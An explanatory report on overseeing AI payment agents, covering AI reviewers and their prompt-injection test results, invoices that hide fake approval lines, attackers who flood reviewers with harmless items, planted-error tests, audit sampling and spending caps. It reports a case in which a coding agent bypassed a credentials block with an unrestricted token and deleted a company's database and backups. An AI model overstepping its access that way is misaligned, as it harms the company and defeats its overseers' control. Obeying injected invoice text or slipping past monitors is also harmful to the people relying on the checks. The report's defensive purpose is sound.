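Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The safety systems may also flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower the share with serious harm even if auto mode were no safer.

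Two outside firms tested deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the reviewer, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios, some involving financial fraud, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so most of the protection seems to have come from the models themselves.

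Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells the agent, and it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The company designed the comparison, chose the measures and published the results to explain a new default setting. But it disclosed the miss rates, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company considering AI review for payments should repeat the test with its own invoices and staff.

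### Shared blind spots and manipulation

An AI reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The paper used older models, such as GPT-4o, but newer models' errors may be no less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer.

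Buying the reviewer from a different vendor probably helps a little, but it does not make the two systems independent. Using the same model for both jobs can also weaken the review, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own, especially if it is harmful.

Because the reviewer and the agent can share blind spots, a company should include mistakes the agent has actually made when it tests the reviewer. An AI that catches 90% of errors invented by employees may catch far fewer of the agent's real errors, which a similar model has already failed to notice. Fixed rules do not share a language model's blind spots, so they can catch some of the errors both models miss. For example, a program can compare the account number on an invoice with the supplier directory.

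Manipulation is harder to prevent in payments than in coding. Anthropic's reviewer can usually do without the outside material, but a payment reviewer often needs information from the invoice, which a fraudster may have written. The fraudster could add a line in tiny white type claiming that the finance director has already approved the payment. AWS warns against relying on a language model to classify risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, and recommends letting fixed rules decide, with the model's opinion as an optional addition. The company could have separate software extract the amount, order number and account number from the invoice, and pass only those fields to the AI reviewer. The AI reviewer could then no longer notice a suspicious sentence in the text, though a person reading the invoice might.

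People can be manipulated too. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Who remains accountable

Regulators want people involved partly because people can be held accountable, a reason that does not depend on catch rates. IMDA says that humans must remain accountable for what agents do, and lists agents that monitor other agents as a complement to human oversight. An AI reviewer cannot explain itself to a court, compensate a supplier or be fired. A manager who must answer for bad payments also has a motive to improve the system that an AI reviewer lacks.

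That argument does not require a person to approve every payment. techUK, a trade association for British technology firms, said the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance did not give firms enough to test whether oversight was real. It proposed requiring that reviewers have the skill, time and authority to challenge a decision. A reviewer who receives hundreds of AI decisions a day does not have enough time to do this.

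The purchasing company could let an AI review routine payments under a named manager who is responsible for its rules, sees its error rate each month and can switch it off. People would still approve payments that could do serious harm. This seems consistent with IMDA's position and Anthropic's advice about high-stakes changes.

### Limits on each reviewer's load

At 12 minutes each, 300 reviews take 60 hours a month and 10,000 take 2,000 hours. One person could finish 300 in about eight days, but would have to check 40 payments a day and do nothing else. If the company instead limits each reviewer to ten payments a day, or two hours of work, each person can review 200 over 20 working days. The company then needs two reviewers for 300 payments and 50 for all 10,000. No study has established the right daily limit for payments, so ten is only a starting point.

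*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation of coding actions to show why such limits could matter. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Sending 64% of actions let through only 42% of the dangerous ones, because the reviewer was less tired. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, which the paper did not measure in people.

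The same simulation tested an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. For a purchasing company, the equivalent would be a fraudster submitting dozens of slightly odd invoices in one morning. If each reviewer has a daily limit, the excess invoices wait until the next day or go to another reviewer, so nobody has to hurry.

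Month-end causes the same difficulty without an attacker. If 120 of the 300 payments arrive in the last two days, two reviewers who can each check ten a day will handle only 40. The company can train more people for those days, ask suppliers to spread their invoices or let some payments wait. If the queue stays too long, it is safer to raise the approval limit openly than to let reviewers spend three minutes on a 12-minute check. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks and rotating people between reviewing the AI's work and doing the task themselves, which keeps their skills in practice.

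### Override rates and response times

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes. Reviewers may be approving actions without properly checking them if they rarely override the agent, respond very quickly, or make decisions that differ sharply from other reviewers' decisions.

When errors are rare, a reviewer's override rate is weak evidence of how careful they are. Suppose a reviewer checks 150 payments a month at a 1% error rate, catches 80% of the errors and never refuses a good payment. They will refuse an average of 1.2 payments a month, with a 30% chance of refusing none in a given month. A manager who treated a month without refusals as evidence of carelessness would often be wrong, and reviewers might start to refuse good payments to protect themselves.

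Response times are more informative because every review produces one. If a reviewer's median time falls from 11 minutes to 3 over six months while the approval rate stays the same, the reviewer may have become faster or stopped reading the files. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews take longer as complexity rises and whether the reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes are high. Someone who spends 40 seconds on both a $1,200 repeat order and a $25,000 payment to a new supplier is probably not reading either file.

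These measures are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers can game them, for example by leaving a payment open during lunch. The data is more useful for deciding when someone needs a break or a smaller queue than for ranking staff.

### Planted errors

A company can measure the catch rate directly by adding false payments to the queue. The 300 payments reviewed each month contain only about three real errors, so collecting 50 would take well over a year. Airports already use this method. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

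For payments, the planted errors could include a duplicate invoice, an amount with an extra zero, and a familiar supplier with a new bank account. If a reviewer approves one, the software has to intercept it before any money moves. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when it does so or which items are planted.

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Across that range, the break-even approval limit runs from roughly $2,250 to $3,000, so a test with 50 errors is large enough to confirm that $2,500 is about right. Comparing two reviewers who saw 25 errors each would require more. Halving the width of the interval would take about 200 planted errors in total.

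The total can also hide a serious weakness. The reviewers might have caught 38 of 40 wrong amounts but only 2 of 10 false suppliers, even though false suppliers could lose the company far more money. The company should plant errors in roughly the proportions it expects to face and report the result for each type.

Planted errors can also improve performance. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for rare letters on a screen, and adding trials with planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common. In another experiment, however, the planted trials did not make it easier to find a letter that never appeared in them. A company that plants only duplicate invoices should therefore not expect its staff to get better at spotting false suppliers.

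This benefit complicates the measurement. If the company plants all 50 errors in one month, about 15% of the payments in the queue will be wrong instead of 1%, and reviewers will probably be more alert than usual. If it plants ten a month for five months, the share will be closer to normal, at about 4%, but the result will take longer. Either way, the catch rate may fall if the planting stops.

Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was stronger when people learned the result of every trial, probably because most results confirmed that there was nothing to find. The company should promptly tell reviewers whether they caught each planted error, but it has less reason to confirm every correct approval.

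The company should test an AI reviewer on the same planted errors. The AI can check a thousand of them without fatigue, so the company can estimate its catch rate more precisely than a person's. Using the same items for both reviewers also shows whether a person catches what the AI misses. If both miss the same false suppliers, a second approval adds expense but little protection, and the company would do better to add a fixed rule, such as phoning every new supplier before its first payment.

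## Auditing a sample of completed transactions

Planted errors measure how reviewers handle the payments they see, but most payments never reach a reviewer. With an approval limit of $1,000, people review 300 of the purchasing company's payments each month. The other 9,700, worth $915,000, go out under fixed rules alone. At a 1% error rate, 97 of them are wrong and cost the company $4,575. The 1% is an assumption, which the company can test by auditing a sample of completed payments.

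An audit has six steps: listing the payments, choosing a rule for selecting payments to check, deciding what counts as an error, checking each selected payment against outside evidence, estimating the error rate, and acting on the result.

### From a list of payments to an error rate

The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) requires auditors to test whether a list is complete before they sample from it. The purchasing company should build its list from the statements of every bank account and card, and check that the total matches the $915,000 that went out. The agent's own log is a poor substitute because it may omit purchases made with, for example, a second card that an employee gave the agent. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US listed companies, notes that in any set of accounts, a sample of recorded items cannot reveal omitted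 ones.

The starting point also determines which errors the auditor can find. An auditor who traces payments on the bank statement back to orders can find payments for things nobody ordered. To find bills that the agent never paid, the auditor can start with delivery notes and look for the matching payments on the bank statement.

Software should then pick the payments at random after the month ends, so nobody can know in advance which ones the auditor will check. Taking every 32nd payment also gives about 300, but the sample can be unrepresentative if payments follow a cycle. If an agent pays the same 32 suppliers in the same order every day, every payment in the sample would be to the same supplier.

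The company should define an error before auditors examine any transactions. GAO's example of a failed control is "invoice not approved and initialed by an authorized individual", which is a breach of procedure, though the money may still have gone to the right place. The company should count breaches and wrong payments separately, because an agent can also follow its mandate exactly and still buy the wrong headsets. A payment with no invoice on file should normally count as an error. GAO lets auditors replace a sampled item only when the test does not apply to it, as with a properly voided cheque. If auditors could replace any payment with missing documents, the worst payments might drop out of the sample.

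For each selected payment, the auditor needs evidence from a source other than the agent, such as the supplier's invoice, a signed delivery note, or a conversation with the employee who wanted the goods. A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any purchase, so an auditor who reads only the agent's account learns little about what happened. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) used independent evidence to measure missing money in more than 600 Indonesian village road projects. He had engineers estimate the quantity and price of everything that went into each road, then compared their figures with the villages' official spending reports.

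An explanation must also account for the size of a difference. In one of GAO's examples, an auditor expects interest costs of $80 million and finds $95 million. Managers reply that the organisation borrowed more and that rates rose, which GAO considers inadequate because it explains only why costs went up, not by how much. The auditor accepts a later answer that accounts for $14.5 million of the $15 million and matches the lenders' letters and loan statements. The purchasing company can apply the same test to smaller amounts. If a courier's bill rises from $4,000 to $4,600 and the agent attributes the increase to a fuel surcharge, the auditor should look up the tariff. A 5% surcharge would account for $200, leaving $400 to investigate.

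### How many payments to check

Suppose that a share p of payments is wrong and the auditor picks n of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of being correct, so:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| True error rate | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding an error | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $590 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 |

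A list of 9,700 payments would need somewhat fewer than 2,995 checks, because the auditor never picks the same payment twice. Even so, looking for an error rate of 0.1% would cost several times the $4,575 the company expects to lose.

By the same formula, if 300 checks find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. At a true rate of 1%, the next 300 payments would contain more than three errors about a third of the time. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects the misreading that they will contain at most three.

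Three errors in 300 checks give a best estimate of 1% for the error rate, but rates from about 0.3% to 2.6% remain plausible. At 2.6%, the company would lose about $11,900 a month on these payments, and its break-even approval limit would fall from $2,500 to about $960. Checking four times as many payments and finding twelve errors in 1,200 would lower the top of the range only to about 1.6%, and those checks would cost $12,000.

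Professional auditors often use much smaller samples. GAO's standard table allows no errors in 45 items, one in 78, two in 105 or three in 132. Each combination gives 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Government auditors use these samples to test whether staff follow a procedure, and combine the results with other evidence. If 1% of a company's payments were wrong, a sample of 45 would have only a 36% chance of including an error.

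GAO forbids auditors from extending a sample that fails and then using its table to pass the larger sample. For example, an auditor might find one error in 45 payments, check 33 more, find nothing, and pass the agent because the table allows one error in 78. An agent with a 5% error rate has a 10% chance of passing on the first 45 payments, and allowing the extension raises its overall chance of passing to 14%.

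These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. Auditors can miss errors even if they examine every transaction, a danger PCAOB calls "nonsampling risk". If they recognise 80% of errors, the company needs 373 checks instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 1% of transactions contain one. The company can measure the share of errors that auditors recognise by planting some, as it does for reviewers.

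Software can compare all 9,700 payments with their orders and invoices at little cost, and the company should use it to look for duplicates and wrong amounts. But the comparison won't catch a false invoice that matches a false order. The company still needs the random sample to find errors that take judgement to recognise.

### Why "audit 10%" is a poor rule

Many policies set the sample as a percentage of transactions. FSI-AgentGov's template, the source of the $25,000 approval limit mentioned earlier, uses flat rates of 5% and 10%. But the formula above uses the number of transactions checked, not the total number. According to the PCAOB, the number of items in a population has "virtually no effect" on the sample size unless the population is very small.

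| Payments a month | 10% sample | Cost | Error rate still possible if the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | $1,000 | 3% |
| 9,700 | 970 | $9,700 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | $100,000 | 0.03% |

The smallest company in the table gets too little information from its audit to confirm a 1% error rate. The largest pays for precision it probably does not need. The purchasing company would spend more than twice as much on auditing as the errors cost it.

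Sampling a fixed percentage works worst for small groups of risky payments. If the company makes 60 payments a month to new suppliers, a 10% sample is six payments, and even if all six are correct, the error rate could still be above a third. The company would do better to check all 60.

Checking a fixed number of payments is a better rule, but 300 checks a month still cost $3,000, about two-thirds of the expected loss. If the agent, its tools and its suppliers stay much the same, the company can check 100 payments a month and combine three months' results, though it would then take longer to detect a new fault.

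### Four ways to choose the sample

Simple random selection gives every payment the same chance of being picked, so it produces an unbiased estimate of the share of payments that are wrong. But 247 of the 300 picks will typically be under $100, because most payments are, and any single fraudulent payment has only a 3% chance of being picked.

Stratified selection divides the list into groups and takes a random sample from each. The company might check 150 payments under $100 and 150 between $100 and $1,000, but it must scale up each group's result separately. If the auditor finds two errors among the small payments and three among the larger ones, the estimates are 107 wrong payments out of 8,000 and 34 out of 1,700, or 1.45% overall. Dividing five errors by 300 would give 1.67%, which is too high because larger payments are overrepresented in the sample.

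With targeted selection, the auditor picks payments that look suspicious, such as those just below the approval limit or those to a supplier whose bank details recently changed. This usually finds more errors per hour than random sampling, but the results apply only to the payments selected. If 15 of 50 suspicious payments are wrong, that does not mean 30% of all the agent's payments are wrong. GAO lets auditors examine a targeted group and draw a random sample from the remainder.

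Money-weighted selection, which auditors call monetary unit sampling, gives every dollar the same chance of being selected. The software lists the payments and keeps a running total. Dividing the $915,000 total by 300 selections gives an interval of $3,050. The software picks a random starting point within the first interval, say dollar 1,200, and selects the payment containing that dollar, then the payments containing dollars 4,250, 7,300 and so on. A $900 payment's chance of selection is $900 divided by $3,050, or about 30%. A $40 payment has a 1.3% chance.

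| Method, with 300 checks | Typical picks under $100 | Chance for one $900 payment | Chance for one $40 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 247 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Stratified, 150 from each group | 150 | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Money-weighted | 105 | 29.5% | 1.3% |
| Targeted | Depends on the criteria | Depends on the criteria | Depends on the criteria |

The method addresses a problem with the usual formulas, which give unreliable margins of error when a sample contains few errors or none, as most samples of accounts do. If the sample contains no errors, the estimated margin can be zero, as if the auditor were certain. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes how Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells worked with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan on the method, which still gives a sensible upper limit. Stringer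 presented it in 1963.

If 300 simple random checks of the purchasing company's payments find no errors, up to 1% of the payments could still be wrong. In the worst case, those are 97 payments of nearly $1,000 each, or about $97,000. If 300 money-weighted checks find no errors, the 1% limit applies to dollars rather than to the number of payments, so wrong payments should total no more than about $9,150.

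When the auditor finds errors, GAO's method divides the wrong amount in each payment by the size of the payment and multiplies the result by the sampling interval, here $3,050. Suppose the money-weighted sample contains a $350 duplicate, a $900 invoice with a $90 overcharge, and a $40 purchase that nobody needed. The duplicate and the unneeded purchase are entirely wrong, so each counts for $3,050. The overcharge is 10% of its invoice, so it counts for $305. Together they give an estimate of $6,405 in wrong payments, or 0.7% of the total. The $40 purchase counts for as much as the $350 duplicate because a $40 payment was much less likely to be selected.

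This calculation holds only if an error cannot exceed the payment. The $49 subscription commits the company to $14,049, so the list should show the whole commitment. Money-weighted selection also never picks actions with no price, such as changing a supplier's bank details, so the company needs a separate sample of those.

Some evidence suggests that larger items deserve more attention. The National Academies report cites a 1981 study of accounts at clients of a large accounting firm, in which items with larger recorded amounts were more likely to be wrong. The median error rate was 2.4% for money owed by customers and 15.4% for inventory, which shows how much the rate can vary between types of record at similar companies. These figures can't be used to estimate an AI agent's error rate, because people kept the books and the researchers used accounts with many errors, which probably made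 the rates higher than normal.

Repetition makes fraud easier to find. Suppose a fake supplier sends one $900 invoice a month. Over a year, a simple random sample of 300 transactions each month has a 31% chance of including at least one of these invoices, while money-weighted sampling has a 98% chance. If the invoices are for $40 instead, the chance falls to 15% with money-weighted sampling but stays at 31% with simple random sampling. A sensible design therefore uses money-weighted sampling for most of the sample and keeps some simple random checks for small payments.

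### Audits as a deterrent

An audit can also prevent errors it never examines, if people behave better because they might be checked. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. In a simple version of this idea, a supplier will not cheat if:

chance of detection × penalty > chance of escaping × gain

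Suppose a supplier hides a $90 overcharge in a $900 invoice, and auditors recognise 80% of the errors in the invoices they check. With money-weighted selection, the chance of detection is about 24%. If the supplier has to return the $90 when caught, a further penalty of about $291 is enough to deter it. With simple random selection, the chance of detection falls to about 2.5%, and the penalty needed rises to about $3,550. Losing a regular customer might cost a supplier that much, but a stranger using a fake company would lose only the payment.

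Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, explains why checking some claims at random can be better than checking them all. In his model, only one party knows how well a project did, and that party bears the cost of any check that proves the result to the other. The best fixed rule is to verify every report of a bad result and no report of a good one. But this is more deterrence than necessary, because every false report would be caught. In one of Townsend's examples, the parties do better by verifying bad reports with a probability below one, which saves money and is still enough to deter false reports.

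Suppose the company's couriers can claim a $60 surcharge for a difficult delivery, and a false claim carries a $200 penalty on top of repayment. If a check always reveals the truth, a courier gains nothing on average by lying once the chance of a check exceeds 60 ÷ 260, or 23%. With 100 claims a month, checking one in four costs $250, while checking them all costs $1,000.

*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) also finds that random audits are best in very general circumstances, and that the auditing party should reward people whose reports prove true. The paper is about taxes and insurance, but the purchasing company could reward suppliers in the same way by paying them within a week of a clean audit instead of the usual 30 days. A reward is especially useful when a contract limits the penalty for a false claim.

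The threat of random audits may not be credible. If the audits work and everyone becomes honest, each further audit costs money and finds nothing, so the company is tempted to stop. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) adds that outsiders find it hard to tell whether someone is following a random policy. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can commit to a tax audit policy by delegating it to a manager with simple incentives based on publicly observable totals. The purchasing company could make someone outside the purchasing team responsible for completing a fixed number of audits each quarter, regardless of the results.

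When a supplier can plausibly dispute an audit's findings, for example by arguing that a delivery was complete, rare audits with heavy penalties may punish honest suppliers. *Disputes, Debt and Equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2014) finds that the prospect of disputes favours smaller penalties and less reliance on random checks. The company should therefore save its heaviest penalties for clear evidence, such as an invoice for goods that the supplier never sent.

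Deterrence may also call for a different sample from the one that best measures errors. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models how to divide a resource among people who all want more of it when only a few of them can be audited. In the solution, claims above a cutoff enter a pool for random audits and those below it go unchecked. This makes sense when people choose what to claim, but an agent's software fault could affect all 8,000 payments under $100, and an audit with a $100 cutoff would never find it.

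Olken's Indonesian study provides evidence that audits deter corruption. Officials in some villages learned that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100%. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, even though many people considered the auditing agency corrupt. The reduction was large enough to justify the cost of the audits. But more than two-thirds of the missing spending remained even when an audit was certain, and the experiment did not test the partial coverage that a purchasing company would use.

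Audits can deter sellers who want to keep a customer and employees who want to keep their jobs. They can also influence the firm that supplies the agent, if its contract makes it pay for errors. They probably don't deter the AI model itself, which has no salary to lose and may not remember the last audit. Telling the model that someone will check its work might change its output, as any instruction might, but the company would have to measure the effect. Using audit findings to change the agent's instructions, tools or permissions is a more reliable way to improve it.

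### Auditing in time to recover the money

If an audit comes too late, the company can still measure the error rate but can't recover the money. If most suppliers accept returns for 30 days and the company audits each month's payments ten days after the month ends, about a third of the payments are more than 30 days old by the time of the audit. If the company instead draws 75 payments a week and checks them three days later, none is more than ten days old.

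An audit can also come too early, since the goods may not have arrived. The auditor can check the payee and amount in the first week, then check the delivery shortly before the reversal window closes. If a payment has no reversal window, its audit can wait, since the only benefit of auditing it quickly is the chance to stop a fault from repeating.

Recovering wrong payments will not by itself cover the audit's $3,000 cost. The average payment under $1,000 is about $94, so a simple random sample of 300 covers about $28,300 and contains about $283 of wrong payments. Money-weighted selection would cover about $72,500 and find roughly $725. The larger benefit comes from fixing the causes of errors. If the agent pays twice whenever a supplier resends an invoice, and this accounts for 30 of the 97 monthly errors, the fault costs the company about $1,415 a month. Fixing it would repay the audit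 in just over two months.

### Findings that nobody acts on

That benefit is lost if nobody acts on the finding. FSI-AgentGov's template assigns audit samples to a low-priority queue with a maximum of 100 items. At a 10% sample rate, the purchasing company's monthly sample would be almost ten times that maximum. Each finding needs a named person responsible for it, a deadline set by the reversal window, and a record of the money recovered and the change that should prevent a repeat.

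People may also dismiss an awkward result as a one-off. If an auditor finds three errors and excludes one because a manager calls it a freak accident, the estimated error rate drops by a third. GAO allows auditors to exclude an unrepresentative error only if they have highly persuasive evidence, have tested for the same error elsewhere and have the audit director's agreement. Before the purchasing company dismisses a duplicate payment as a one-off, it should search all 9,700 payments for others like it.

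PCAOB notes that fraud calls for a wider response than an ordinary mistake. If the sample contains one invoice from a false supplier, the auditor should examine every payment to that supplier, find out who or what added it to the directory, and check the other suppliers added in the same way. The auditor should switch from random sampling to this targeted search without waiting for next month's sample.

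## Limits and triggers that stop the agent or call a person

Audits examine payments days after the money has gone. A fault that repeated a payment every minute would send 4,320 payments in three days. A company therefore also needs software that checks each payment and the running totals before the money leaves.

That software can respond in three ways. A hard limit refuses the payment, which suits payments that would almost never be right, such as a transfer to a casino. A trigger either holds the payment for a person to review or lets it through and alerts someone, which suits payments that look odd but often turn out to be fine. A breaker stops the agent from paying anything until a person restarts it. Breakers are for signs that the agent itself has gone wrong, because a faulty agent can attempt another bad payment after one is refused.

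### The usual settings

The table shows invented settings for the 9,700 payments a month that the purchasing company's agent makes without approval, about 320 a day.

| What the software checks | Refuse the payment | Hold it or alert a person | Stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee and category | Banned category, such as gambling | First payment to a new payee | Three attempts in a day to pay in a banned category |
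| Number of payments | Second payment of the same invoice | More than 40 in an hour | More than 100 in an hour |
| Price | More than three times the usual price | More than 30% above the usual price | Ten price alarms in an hour |
| Time and place | Delivery to a country where the company has no office | New delivery address | Agent's credentials in use on an unknown server |
| Total spending | Payment that would take the day's total above $45,000 | Day's total above $38,000 | Half the daily cap spent within an hour |

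A list of permitted payees protects better than a list of banned ones, which cannot block fraudsters who have not yet been identified. But the agent cannot use a cheaper new seller until someone adds it to the list. Limits based on merchant category are looser. Card networks give each merchant a four-digit category code, but the code identifies the type of business, not the items bought. An office-supplies store may also sell gift cards, which a fraudster can easily turn into cash.

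A price check needs a reference price. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, recommends having a substitute ready when reference data is missing. For a purchase, the software could use the last price paid, or other sellers' quotes if there is no last price, and hold the payment if it has neither. But if a supplier raises its price by 5% every month, a comparison with the previous month's price never reaches a 30% limit, though the price is about 80% higher after a year. A second comparison with the price a year earlier would catch this.

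Time and place are standard signs of fraud on a person's card, but they are less useful for an agent that works all night from a data centre. The delivery address is usually more informative than the agent's location. Lower overnight limits still make sense because nobody may be awake to answer an alarm.

### Enforcing limits in the payment system

An agent may break an instruction such as "never spend more than $500" because the model loses track of it in a long session or follows a prompt injection. A card limit does not depend on the model. When the agent tries to pay, the merchant sends a request to the card issuer, whose software checks the amount, the merchant's category and the total spent so far against the card's settings, and declines the request if it breaks any of them.

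A company can issue a separate card for each agent or even each task. For the twelve headsets, it might limit the card to $1,200, one merchant and two days. But the issuer sees only the merchant and the total, so it cannot tell twelve headsets from twelve games consoles at the same price. Some merchants, such as hotels, can also collect more at settlement than the issuer first authorised.

IMDA recommends fixed limits of this kind over instructions to the model, and more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. It accepts that a model may be better at spotting risks that are hard to write as rules. One of its case studies is a payroll agent run by Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Separate secure hardware then checks every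 action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. A cap set for one run can be much tighter than a standing limit, which has to leave room for the busiest month.

Consumers can get some of the same protection more simply. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, head of the identity firm Nametag, advises giving an agent its own checking account with a limited balance. The balance is then a hard limit, provided the account has no overdraft and is not refilled automatically from another one.

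An agent with a second way to pay can get around any of these controls. Stephen T, a financial crime specialist who responded to the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance, warns that agents and the people manipulating them will use whichever payment channel has the weakest controls. The company therefore needs the same limits on cards, bank transfers and digital wallets. He adds that it should control changes to the limits as carefully as the payments themselves, since anyone who can quietly change a limit can get around it.

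An incident in April 2026 involved no payment but shows how an agent can work around an obstacle. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, ran into a credentials problem during a routine task. It found an unrestricted access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the company's main database and all the backups in nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The founder, Jer Crane, concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

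### A gift of $450,000

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger on social media cryptocurrency worth about $450,000, when it had set out to give about $300. Its developer, Nik Pash, writes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that he had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers had also created a cryptocurrency in its name and sent it 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sent them to people who begged for money.

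Then a software error made the agent's session impossible to load, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent picked up the habit again from its old conversations, but it had no record of the 52 million tokens. When someone asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth. It checked its balance after the purchase instead of before, mistook its whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent everything. Pash found no sign of an attack, and nobody can reverse a transfer of this kind.

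The loss was partly on paper, since selling 5% of a joke currency at once would have pushed down its price. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, puts the value at $441,000. The detailed explanation comes only from Pash, who tells it as a comic story, though he had little reason to invent a mistake that embarrassed him.

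A wallet that blocked any transfer above $1,000 would have stopped the gift, even if the agent had its balance wrong. Limiting the money Pash put in did not work because other people could add more. The crash would also have erased any spending limit that the agent had only been given in conversation. A company could also treat a crash or memory reset as a trigger to hold every payment until someone has confirmed that the agent's account information matches the bank's.

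### False alarms

A $1,000 limit would rarely stop a good payment when gifts are $300, but most triggers are less precise. Suppose the purchasing company applies a trigger to the 9,700 automatic payments, and it flags 70% of bad payments and 2% of good ones. Reviewers check each flagged payment at the usual cost of $10 and catch 80% of the errors they see.

| Error rate | Bad payments flagged | Good payments flagged | Alarms that are right | Cost of reviews | Loss prevented |
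|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68 | 192 | 26% | $2,600 | $2,562 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 194 | 3.4% | $2,006 | $256 |

Although the trigger is 35 times more likely to flag a bad payment than a good one, most of its alarms are false because good payments are so much more common. If the agent makes a tenth as many errors, the number of false alarms barely changes, but their share of all alarms rises to almost 97%. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

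At the 1% error rate, the company roughly breaks even. The average automatic payment is about $94, so a correct alarm prevents a loss of about $38 on average. At least 27% of alarms therefore have to be right to cover the reviews. But the result depends heavily on payment size. For payments between $100 and $1,000, the trigger raises about 46 alarms, which cost $456 to review and save $1,666. For payments under $100, it raises about 214, which cost $2,144 to review and save only $896.

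Reviewing alarms on the small payments therefore loses about $1,250 a month, or $15,000 a year, if the only benefit is catching individual errors. It is worth doing if the alarms also reveal at least one fault a year that would otherwise cost $15,000, such as a loop that places 750 unneeded $40 orders, with half the money unrecoverable. The company could look for these rare, large faults more cheaply by letting single alarms on payments under $100 pass and calling a person only when several involve the same supplier or occur within the same hour.

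Adding triggers makes the problem worse. If five independent triggers each flag 2% of good payments, together they flag 9.6%, or about 920 false alarms a month, which would cost $9,200 to review. Tightening one trigger may be worth more than adding another. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% reduces the monthly cost of reviews from $2,600 to about $1,640, and the savings from catching bad payments stay the same if the trigger still flags 70% of them. The company can test different settings on the past three months' payments before letting a trigger hold any.

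### What a spending cap does

A spending cap needs no judgement about individual payments. The purchasing company's automatic payments total $915,000 a month, or $30,500 a day on average, so a cap of $45,000 a day allows spending almost 50% above the average.

Suppose a fault makes the agent send a needless $900 payment every minute, and nobody notices for three days. The agent would send about $3.9 million without a cap, but at most $135,000 with the daily cap. Some of that $135,000 would normally go to legitimate payments, but the fault would use up each day's allowance in 50 minutes, and the software would then refuse nearly all other payments that day. The breaker in the table, which trips when the agent spends half the daily cap within an hour, would stop the agent after 25 minutes and $22,500.

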